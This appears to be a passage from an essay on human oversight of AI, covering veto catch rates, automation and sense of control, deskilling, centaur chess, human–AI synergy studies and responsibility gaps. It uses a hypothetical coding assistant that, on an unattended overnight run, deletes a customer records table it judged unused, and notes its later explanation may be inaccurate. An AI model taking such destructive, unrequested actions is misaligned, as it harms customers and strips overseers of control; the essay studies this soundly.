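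The alternative is to have someone else carefully re-examine a sample of the requests the reviewer approved. This shows what kinds of real mistakes get through, but it takes more work. The best reviewer in the first table leaves only 1 bad request among 97 approvals, so an auditor would have to examine dozens of approvals to have a good chance of finding it.

### Feeling in control

Asking reviewers whether they feel in control would be easier but unreliable, because people can feel in control when a machine has acted for them, or have control without much feeling of it.

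Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied the effect of automation on this feeling. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft supervised a simulated one and changed its heading when another aircraft got in the way. There were four levels of automation:

- The participant chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out.
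- The computer chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

Participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. They also estimated the delay between the command and the message reporting its result, because people tend to underestimate the delay between their own voluntary actions and the effects. As automation increased, the ratings fell at every step and the estimated delays got longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a gradual loss of the sense of control.

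At the first three levels, nothing happened until the participant pressed the button, but participants still felt less in control as the computer took over choosing and setting the heading. The third level resembles setting 2 of the coding assistant, where the programmer approves a command that she didn't choose. She may feel less responsible for it than if she had typed it, even though she could have stopped it.

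In the opposite case, a machine moves a person's body and the person feels that she did it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked people to tap a target on a screen as soon as it appeared. Electrical stimulation of a forearm muscle could make the finger tap before they would have tapped on their own. Participants rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

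In the first study, 12 people each tapped 50 times, with the stimulation coming at random times. When the stimulation came just as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.3. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to people's normal reaction time, the rating was 6.8, but the tap was no faster than usual. At delays in between, the stimulation could speed up a tap by as much as 80 milliseconds and people still gave an average rating of 5.1. One participant said that when he answered 7, he hadn't noticed the stimulation moving him.

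In a second study, with 12 other people, the stimulation came 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. The taps were equally fast whether participants tried to tap or relaxed and let the machine do it, which suggests that the machine determined when the finger moved. But participants who relaxed gave a median rating of 1 for how much the action felt like their own, while those who tried to tap gave much higher ratings. The feeling seems to have depended on the machine doing what they already intended, at about the time they expected to do it.

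Kasahara and colleagues deliberately gave participants no choice about whether to tap, so they didn't test a veto. Still, the result suggests why a person may not notice that a helpful system has taken over. As long as it does what she was about to do, its actions can feel like hers. She would find out only when she wanted something different, which is when she would need to stop it. Together with the confident wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, this is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's sense of control as evidence that her veto works.

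### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a mistake, and she may lose that knowledge if the system does the work for years. The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI detection systems mark possible growths on the screen. The doctor can ignore a mark, and still has to find any growths the system misses.

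A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

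But the study was observational and covered only three months on each side of the change. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed over time because of the season or for other reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also advises caution, although it takes the possible effect on doctors' behaviour seriously.

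Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was gone, which is not a significant difference. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but their adjusted rates before and after AI use were also about the same. So the study found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

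The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, although it is larger and followed the doctors prospectively. Like the Polish study, it had no randomised comparison group, and it measured detection differently. It also tested doctors after the AI had been withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while their centres used it routinely on others. People may pay less attention when they have just been relying on a system, and recover once it is permanently removed.

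AI may even help beginners learn. In a retrospective study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that trainees who had learned with AI detection later did better on their own than those who had learned without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025).

The evidence doesn't settle whether reviewers will lose their skills or keep them. An employer who relies on a veto can find out by occasionally having reviewers do some of the work without the system. This would also help reduce omission errors, because finding what a system has missed takes much the same skill as working without it.

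### When a veto stops counting as oversight

A veto is nominal if the reviewer can't act within the intervention window or is no more likely to reject bad requests than good ones. A programmer at setting 2 who approves every command without reading it works more slowly than one who has switched approvals off, but provides no more oversight.

A reviewer may do better than chance and still not do well enough. How well she needs to do depends on how many bad acts the company can tolerate:

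catch rate needed = 1 − (bad acts the company can tolerate ÷ bad acts the system requests).

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests a month and 40 are bad. If the bad requests would put wrong labels on bug reports and the company can tolerate 10 of them, the reviewer has to catch 75%. If each would expose customers' data and the company can tolerate only 1, the reviewer has to catch 97.5%. The best group in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected 42% of wrong answers. Professionals reviewing familiar work may do much better, but a company would need strong evidence before relying on the veto alone to prevent data exposure. If the veto falls short, the company can restrict the assistant's access so that fewer harmful requests are possible.

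The company should also produce the evidence, because it can plant test requests and the reviewer can't. If it has never tested the veto, it doesn't know whether the veto adds any oversight beyond its other safeguards. A test on one kind of request also doesn't show how the reviewer will handle another kind, or twice as many requests.

If the veto passes such tests, supervising the reviewer covers most of what supervising the system would, at least for the acts she is asked to approve. It is then fair to hold her responsible for approving a bad act if she had the time and information to recognise it. If a company gives her hundreds of requests an hour and no way to check them, her approval is weak evidence of what she chose, and the people who set up the review are mainly responsible.

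## What the human adds to a human–AI team

A reviewer may catch some of a system's mistakes and still not improve the results, because she also overrules it when it is right. This suggests another test, by which a system extends its user as long as she contributes something to the result and otherwise acts on its own. By this test, the coding assistant extends a programmer who turns its rough suggestions into working code. If the code would have been just as good without her, the assistant is acting on its own, even at setting 2, where she approves every command.

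An employer could apply this test by comparing the team's results with those of the person alone and the system alone. Chess players have made this comparison since the 1990s.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he describes a match he played the next year against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player used a PC running the chess program of his choice. The computers caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. Kasparov called this "Advanced Chess", and a team of a human and a computer later became known as a centaur. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

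In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, whereas a grandmaster usually needs 2500. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into positions, and describes the winning combination as "weak human + machine + better process".

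The human advantage in those years was real but narrow. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later chess program to evaluate the moves of freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and those of computers playing alone. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's top moves, but by average error size they did slightly worse than the computers. In June 2007, a computer playing alone came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

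Chess programs then became much stronger. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the human's main job had been to decide which program to follow when they disagreed, but that for years the programs had been too strong for this to help. Choosing between programs has become useful again because they now work in more varied ways, but another program makes the choice. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired a strong chess engine with a weaker model that imitates human players. The weaker model could in principle still improve the team, but a trained network was better than a chess expert at recognising when to follow which partner. So even if a person knows something the machine doesn't, the team may not need a person to decide when to use that knowledge.

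The best recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players may use computers freely and think about a move for days. *The Spectator*'s *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts only one ordinary win in the 120 games of the world championship that ended in 2022, leaving out a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all 10 wins followed the sudden death of one player, and that the ten opponents who won this way shared the title. By 23 August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the following final, and all of these were draws, according to Tani's 2026 report.

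Jon Edwards, who won the 2022 title, still thinks the human matters. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he describes his contribution as finding an effective interface between human reasoning and computing power, for example by choosing openings that leave room for long manoeuvres. But The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one game, and that his two wins came from the clerical error and the forfeits. The draws show that differences between the players now hardly ever affect who wins, but they don't prove that the humans add nothing, since no computer plays alone in these events.

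Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess. In engine chess, people select, tune and govern the programs, but the programs play by themselves. Once programs entered the competition, skill at chess stopped helping, but skill at working with the programs made a lasting difference. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related.

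Engine chess is a problem for the contribution test. The person who tuned the program may be the reason it wins, so by this test the program extends her. But she chooses none of its moves, and watching her during the game would not help anyone predict its next one. The same is true of a programmer who writes an excellent instruction for an overnight run.

### Augmentation and synergy

Experimenters avoid the difficulty Licklider foresaw in separating the two contributions by measuring the team against each member working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two results. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone, and synergy means that it does better than the better of its two members. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write them as differences in performance:

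augmentation = team − human alone

synergy = team − the better of human alone and AI alone.

Suppose a person answers 80% of questions correctly, an AI system 90%, and the two together 87%. The system augments the person by 7 points, but synergy is −3 points because the person lowers the system's result from 90% to 87%. An employer who compared only the person's results before and after she got the system would see the 7-point gain but wouldn't notice that the system scores higher without her.

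The 3-point difference in accuracy between the system alone and the team is a net figure. On 100 questions, the system alone makes 10 mistakes and the team makes 13. The person might have corrected 4 of the system's 10 mistakes and changed 7 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones. She would then have caught 40% of the system's mistakes, even though the system would do better alone.

If the system's accuracy is a, a reviewer improves on it only when

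share of mistakes she corrects × (1 − a) > share of right answers she spoils × a.

When the system is 90% accurate, a human reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects mistakes at more than 9 times the rate at which she spoils right answers. When it is 99% accurate, she has to correct them at more than 99 times that rate. Suppose she corrects 40% of mistakes and spoils 2% of right answers. With these same rates, she adds 2.2 percentage points to the accuracy of the 90% system but takes 1.6 points from that of the 99% system.

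Ciancarini and Pareschi say that a person working with a far stronger machine can become an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve the machine's choices and many to spoil them. This is probably much of what happened to the human in centaur chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can still add value at a higher level, by setting objectives, choosing tools, handling exceptions and governing the system.

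### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, they found augmentation, meaning that teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but no synergy, because teams did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

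When the human alone beat the AI alone, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which people did worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at classifying pictures of birds. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The table also includes a GPT-4 trial, described by Margondai and colleagues, that scored physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

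| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation (points) | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 (not significant) | −16 |

Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was negative for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and positive for creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference was statistically significant, but there were only 34 results for creation tasks, and their average wasn't significantly different from zero. It is therefore too early to conclude that a programmer improves on her assistant because writing code is creative.

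Most of the systems in these experiments predate generative AI, and all of them predate current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered generative AI with a review that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. Its October 2026 run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The review also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models. Still, two largely separate sets of studies now indicate that synergy is not the usual result.

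A human–AI team sometimes does better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve, so they weren't just copying its answers. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one leaves less for a person to correct.

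How people work with the AI may also matter. In the 2026 review, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and with negative synergy when they didn't. A reviewer who never finds out which of her decisions were wrong has little chance to learn when to overrule the system.

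### Centaurs and cyborgs at work

The chess term "centaur" has spread to office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants tasks to do with generative AI and described two ways of using it. "Centaurs" give some parts of the work to the AI and do the rest themselves. "Cyborgs" work with it on almost everything, passing drafts and ideas back and forth. Margondai and colleagues report that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were within the AI's abilities. On a task just beyond those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those without it.

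A follow-up by Randazzo and colleagues added a third group, "self-automators", who hand the AI most of the task. According to On EdTech (2026), about 60% of the consultants were cyborgs and only about 14% were centaurs. Fortune (2026) reports that both groups produced more persuasive work than the self-automators. Centaurs kept control of the analysis and avoided being misled by confident but wrong recommendations. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own work, and its replies persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have done well because they were better analysts to begin with.

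The cyborgs put a lot of work into the result, but that did not guarantee good supervision, because some of their checking relied on the system they were supposed to be checking. A manager who saw only how hard they worked might have trusted the answer too much. With a centaur, a manager can at least ask which parts the AI did and have someone check those separately.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

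On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By the contribution test, Claude would have started as an extension of Alpöge and ended up acting largely on its own, with no clear moment when this changed.

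Nobody can calculate the synergy, because nobody knows whether Claude would have found the November proof without Alpöge. An attempt a few months earlier offers a rough comparison. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 other Claude agents to vet its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. It produced a partial result but didn't prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but so may a better model or more computing time.

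People contributed to the earlier result in other ways. They set the problem, and Anthropic says that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research. Claude had recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings.

The November proof needed checking however much of it came from Alpöge. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no one could have checked it by questioning him about his part. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the Lean community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. A program can check that each step follows, but people still have to make sure that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

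### Authority, aims and the duty to stop

Most of the experiments give people a task with a known measure of success, so they can't show what a person contributes by choosing the task. A programmer may write none of the code in an overnight run but still decide which bug is worth fixing. If she picks the wrong one, a better assistant will finish sooner but won't make up for her choice.

A person can also have authority over a decision without making the team's predictions more accurate. Suppose an AI system predicts better than any doctor or patient which operations will prolong life. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't improve the system's predictions, but she hasn't made an error either, since she may care about things other than living longer. The hospital still needs her consent because the decision is hers, and her refusal shouldn't be counted as a loss of accuracy.

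The duty to stop a system is easy to undervalue because it may matter only rarely. Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 commands in a month. She wrongly blocks 20, each of which sets the team back 15 minutes, and stops one that would have deleted customer records and taken 200 hours to repair. The team has made 19 more wrong decisions than it would have without her, but she has saved it 200 hours of work and lost it only 5. In most months there may be no such destructive command, and she will seem to contribute nothing. Leaving aside her own time, she is still worth having if she stops one more than once every 40 months.

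So a person's contribution to accuracy can't show whether she should keep her authority. A large contribution also doesn't show that a system needs no overseer, as engine chess and the Riemann proof illustrate. But the measurements can show whether her review protects anyone from the system's mistakes. The employer needs her catch rate and false-alarm rate for that, as with the veto, because neither can be worked out from the net figure. If she catches almost nothing, somebody has to check the system's output in another way.

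If a human worker lowers the team's accuracy on routine decisions, her employer may reasonably take those decisions away from her. But the employer then has to decide who will set the system's aims, notice its mistakes and have the power to stop it. If nobody is given those jobs, the managers who removed her are responsible for the gap. If she keeps the duty to stop the system and has a real chance to do so, she can be responsible for failing to stop it, even if she contributed nothing to its work.

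## Moral responsibility when control is shared

An overnight assistant may do harm that nobody ordered or foresaw. Suppose the programmer asks it to speed up a slow page on the company's website. At 2am it deletes a table of customer records it judges unused, and hundreds of customers lose their order histories. The programmer was asleep, her manager had never heard of the table, and the assistant's developer knew nothing about the company's database. Some philosophers argue that it would be unfair to blame anyone in cases like this.

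### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm that it seems someone should answer for, though no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, because she can learn from the manual what to expect and so has control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

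Matthias argues that machines that learn while they operate don't fit this arrangement. He imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this data to choose its route. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the operator won't have steered it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered on Mars.

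Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument that Matthias and Sparrow share runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could control or foresee it.
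2. No human could control or foresee what the machine did.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So there is no one whom it would be fair to blame.

Sparrow thinks only some automated weapons create a responsibility gap. He regards the weapons that existed in 2007 as similar to other long-range weapons, and argues that blaming designers and commanders becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. Matthias's argument depends on machines learning during operation. A coding assistant's model doesn't learn during a run, but its developer still can't predict its individual commands.

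### Control over the risk

The second premise is the weakest, because a person can control whether to take a risk without controlling what comes of it. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may miss, and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow rejects this reply for highly autonomous weapons. He says it treats a "smart" weapon as merely unreliable, when in fact the weapon differs by choosing its own targets. If the weapon really chooses, the officer's orders don't determine what it does.

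Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe an answer from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Even if a commander has no control over a particular harm, she controls the risk of it, and that is enough to hold her responsible.

This answer works well for the deleted table. Suppose one overnight run in 1,000 destroys something valuable, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A programmer who uses the assistant on 250 nights a year has about a 22% chance of at least one such loss, and a company with 100 such programmers should expect about 25 losses a year. A manager can tell from these figures that some customers will probably lose their data, and she can stop the assistant from deleting tables. She doesn't need a guarantee that the assistant will avoid a particular error, though Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't provide one. Matthias himself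 allows that the manufacturer of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but the victims may not need to establish any other responsibility.

Blaming someone for taking a risk is still different from blaming her for the harm. Two programmers might give their assistants the same permissions, and only one might lose data. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, explains that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin raise this problem for automated cars. Everyone who uses such a car imposes a similar risk, so it seems unfair to single out the unlucky ones. They propose that all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. By the same reasoning, the two programmers are equally to blame if the permissions were careless, and neither is to blame if they were reasonable.

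Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame. Königs also thinks that believers in responsibility gaps haven't clearly explained what human behaviour would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

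It might be better to compare the machine with the person it replaced. If the company had hired a contractor for the night and he had deleted the table without checking whether anyone used it, he would be to blame, even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. If the assistant does the same thing despite the same precautions, there may be nobody to blame. This gap is real but much smaller than the argument suggests, because it covers only harms that remain after everyone involved has taken reasonable care.

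### Blaming the machine

Sparrow defends the third premise by asking what it would take to punish a machine. People could destroy it or, if it earned wages, withhold some of them. But he thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that others would regret if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone the risk of dying. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to be responsible themselves.

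Nyholm uses a different standard, by which a responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and defend or change them in response. This standard doesn't mention suffering. He was writing about automated cars and weapons, which can't do this. Current coding assistants come closer. If the programmer asks in the morning why the table is gone, the assistant may give its reasons, accept that it should have checked, and offer to restore the data. It's debatable whether this counts as understanding criticism, and the assistant's explanation may not be accurate.

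Even if the assistant deserved some blame, the people who gave it access to the table would not be excused. A manager who gives a contractor the keys without checking his references is still at fault if the contractor steals something. So people's responsibility doesn't depend on whether machines can be responsible too.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that any gap exists and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. According to Oimann and Tollon, Tigard disagrees with Sparrow about what responsibility is. Sparrow asks whether someone has the necessary capacities, such as control, before asking whether to hold them responsible. Tigard follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who started from how people actually hold each other responsible, for example by resenting what someone did. These practices take several forms,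 and demanding an explanation from someone is different from blaming them.

Tigard's approach helps explain why the company owes its customers an account of what happened to their records, even if nobody there deserves blame. But the ways people hold each other responsible can be unfair. Oimann and Tollon point out that young children wouldn't become morally responsible just because most people started treating them as if they were. The same is true of adults who are blamed for something they could hardly have prevented.

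### Whether a gap would matter

Sparrow thinks a responsibility gap is enough to make a weapon unethical. He argues that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, because otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which autonomous weapons might do better than soldiers.

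Outside war, the main worry is that people will take less care if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs replies that careless people can still be blamed, since a responsibility gap arises only if people were careful. He is right in principle, but outsiders have to be able to tell who was careful. If only the company can see what the assistant did and who set its permissions, a careless manager can claim to have been careful and unlucky.

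Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A company director might agree in advance to answer for every overnight run. Customers would have someone to turn to, and it would be less unfair to her because she agreed to it. But her agreement wouldn't make the runs safer unless she also had the power to restrict or stop them.

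### Meaningful human control

People can also design a system so that someone is in a position to be responsible for it before anything goes wrong. In debates about autonomous weapons, this idea became known as meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person present isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

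Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and that it would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can similarly do what people want for a while without tracking their reasons.

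The reasons can come from the user or from others, such as designers or lawmakers. They can also be bad reasons, because a system can be under human control and still serve a bad purpose.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a pilot who is locked into a system that won't let him avoid a collision. He may be responsible if he should have checked the system beforehand. If he had no way of finding the problem, responsibility may trace back to the designers or inspectors instead.

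The table applies both conditions to the customer records.

| Condition | Setting 2: the programmer approves each command | Setting 4: the assistant works overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | She can supply a reason the assistant missed, for example that the accounts team still uses the table | The assistant has to check for recent use itself, or its software has to block the deletion |
| Tracing | She understands the command and knows that she answers for approving it | Whoever allowed the run understands what the assistant could delete and knows that they answer for allowing it |

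The attended assistant can fail both conditions if the programmer approves commands without reading them. Her presence doesn't make the assistant respond to her reasons, and she doesn't understand what she is approving, though her responsibility may still trace back to her decision not to read them. The overnight assistant can meet both conditions if she has blocked all deletions and knows exactly what else it can do. She may then have more meaningful control while asleep than she would by approving commands unread.

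A company could test tracking by giving the assistant two copies of a project. In one, nobody has used the table for years, and in the other, the accounts team used it yesterday. If the assistant deletes both tables, it isn't responding to the reason that matters. To test tracing, the company could ask the person responsible for the run to name the worst thing the assistant could do. If that person has no idea, putting their name on a form doesn't satisfy the condition.

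Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these tests leave room for disagreement about which reasons are relevant, and that someone has to decide how reliably a system must respond to them.

### Agents under supervision

Nyholm accepts that automated cars and weapons are agents, but denies that they usually act on their own. He distinguishes several kinds of agency. A robot that looks for objects and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules about how to pursue its goal. An agent at the next level follows rules under the supervision of someone who can stop it or take over. Responsible agency, which involves answering criticism, is more advanced than any of these.

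Nyholm argues that people should usually think of automated systems as supervised agents. The system and certain humans work together, but the humans start, supervise and manage what it does. Responsibility therefore lies with those humans, but it is hard to decide which of them are responsible, and for what.

He compares two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in California. Google said it bore "some responsibility" and promised to update the software. In May, a driver in the United States died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors hadn't detected. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible", but also promised to improve the sensors. If managing a system is a reason to be responsible for it, Tesla's statement was incomplete, because only Tesla could change how well the car detected trucks, even though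 the driver was supposed to supervise it on the road.

The same division applies to the coding assistant. The programmer writes the instruction, her employer decides what the assistant may access, and the developer trains and updates the model. Each supervises a different part of what the assistant does, and more than one of them may be to blame for the same deletion.

Nyholm is right that there are usually people behind a system who could have managed it better. But the word "supervised" can overstate their control. If the assistant can delete the table before anyone can stop it, nobody is supervising the deletion. The people who allowed the run may still be responsible for the deletion because they left it unsupervised.

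### The moral crumple zone

A person who seems to be supervising an automated system may get more than her share of the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

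Sparrow similarly warns that if armies always hold the commanding officer responsible, they may punish officers for things they couldn't control. Nyholm reports that the philosopher John Danaher argues that people who suffer harm have a strong desire to find someone to punish. This desire may help explain why the nearest person gets the blame when many people share control.

The best-known example involves one of Uber's self-driving test cars, which hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied on a safety driver to intervene,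 but the driver was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety inadequately, overseeing its safety drivers poorly, and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

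She was partly at fault. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had more control than the crew of flight 610, who had never heard of MCAS. But Uber chose to rely on a person watching a car that usually drove itself, and it had stopped putting a second employee in the car to help. Experiments had shown long before 2018 that people monitor automation poorly, so the people who designed the testing programme should have expected some drivers to lose concentration. They also had more power than she did to prevent a death when that happened. Her punishment doesn't reflect how much of the danger other people created.

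A programmer could end up in the same position. If an overnight run goes badly, her colleagues may blame her first because the assistant used her accounts, even if her manager chose its permissions and told her to run it overnight.

### Monitoring a system without blaming it

The Uber software needed its own monitoring, because nobody watching the safety driver could have discovered how it handled a pedestrian with a bicycle. Needing monitoring doesn't make the software morally blameworthy for Herzberg's death, any more than needing a handler makes a guard dog blameworthy. Blame depends on what someone knew, what they could control and how much care they took. So a company can monitor a coding assistant as closely as it would a new employee without deciding whether the assistant is a moral agent.

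Monitoring the system also makes it easier to blame people fairly. Suppose the record of the overnight run shows that the assistant was about to ask whether anyone used the table, but a setting prevented it from stopping for questions. An investigator can then find out who chose the setting and why. Without the record, the company would know only that the programmer's account had deleted the table.

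The strongest worry about this approach is that it encourages people to call systems agents, which makes it easier for companies to disown what the systems do. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object to the growing tendency to call AI systems "(moral) agents". A company that says "our AI agent made an unauthorised deletion" makes the assistant sound like a disobedient employee. The statement may be accurate, since the assistant chose to delete the table without being told to, but it leaves out who gave the assistant permission to delete tables. Separate monitoring could make the excuse more convincing, because the company could point to the checks that the "agent" had failed.

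The worry is a good reason to use the word carefully, but avoiding it wouldn't solve the problem. A company that calls its system a tool can blame the user instead, as Tesla did when it said the customer was always in control. Both descriptions can hide the decisions of the people who built and deployed the system. An incident report can prevent this by naming those decisions along with what the system did. It might record that the assistant deleted the table at 2am, that the head of engineering had given overnight runs permission to delete data, and that nobody had tested how those runs would use it. The law can also rule out a system's autonomy as a defence.

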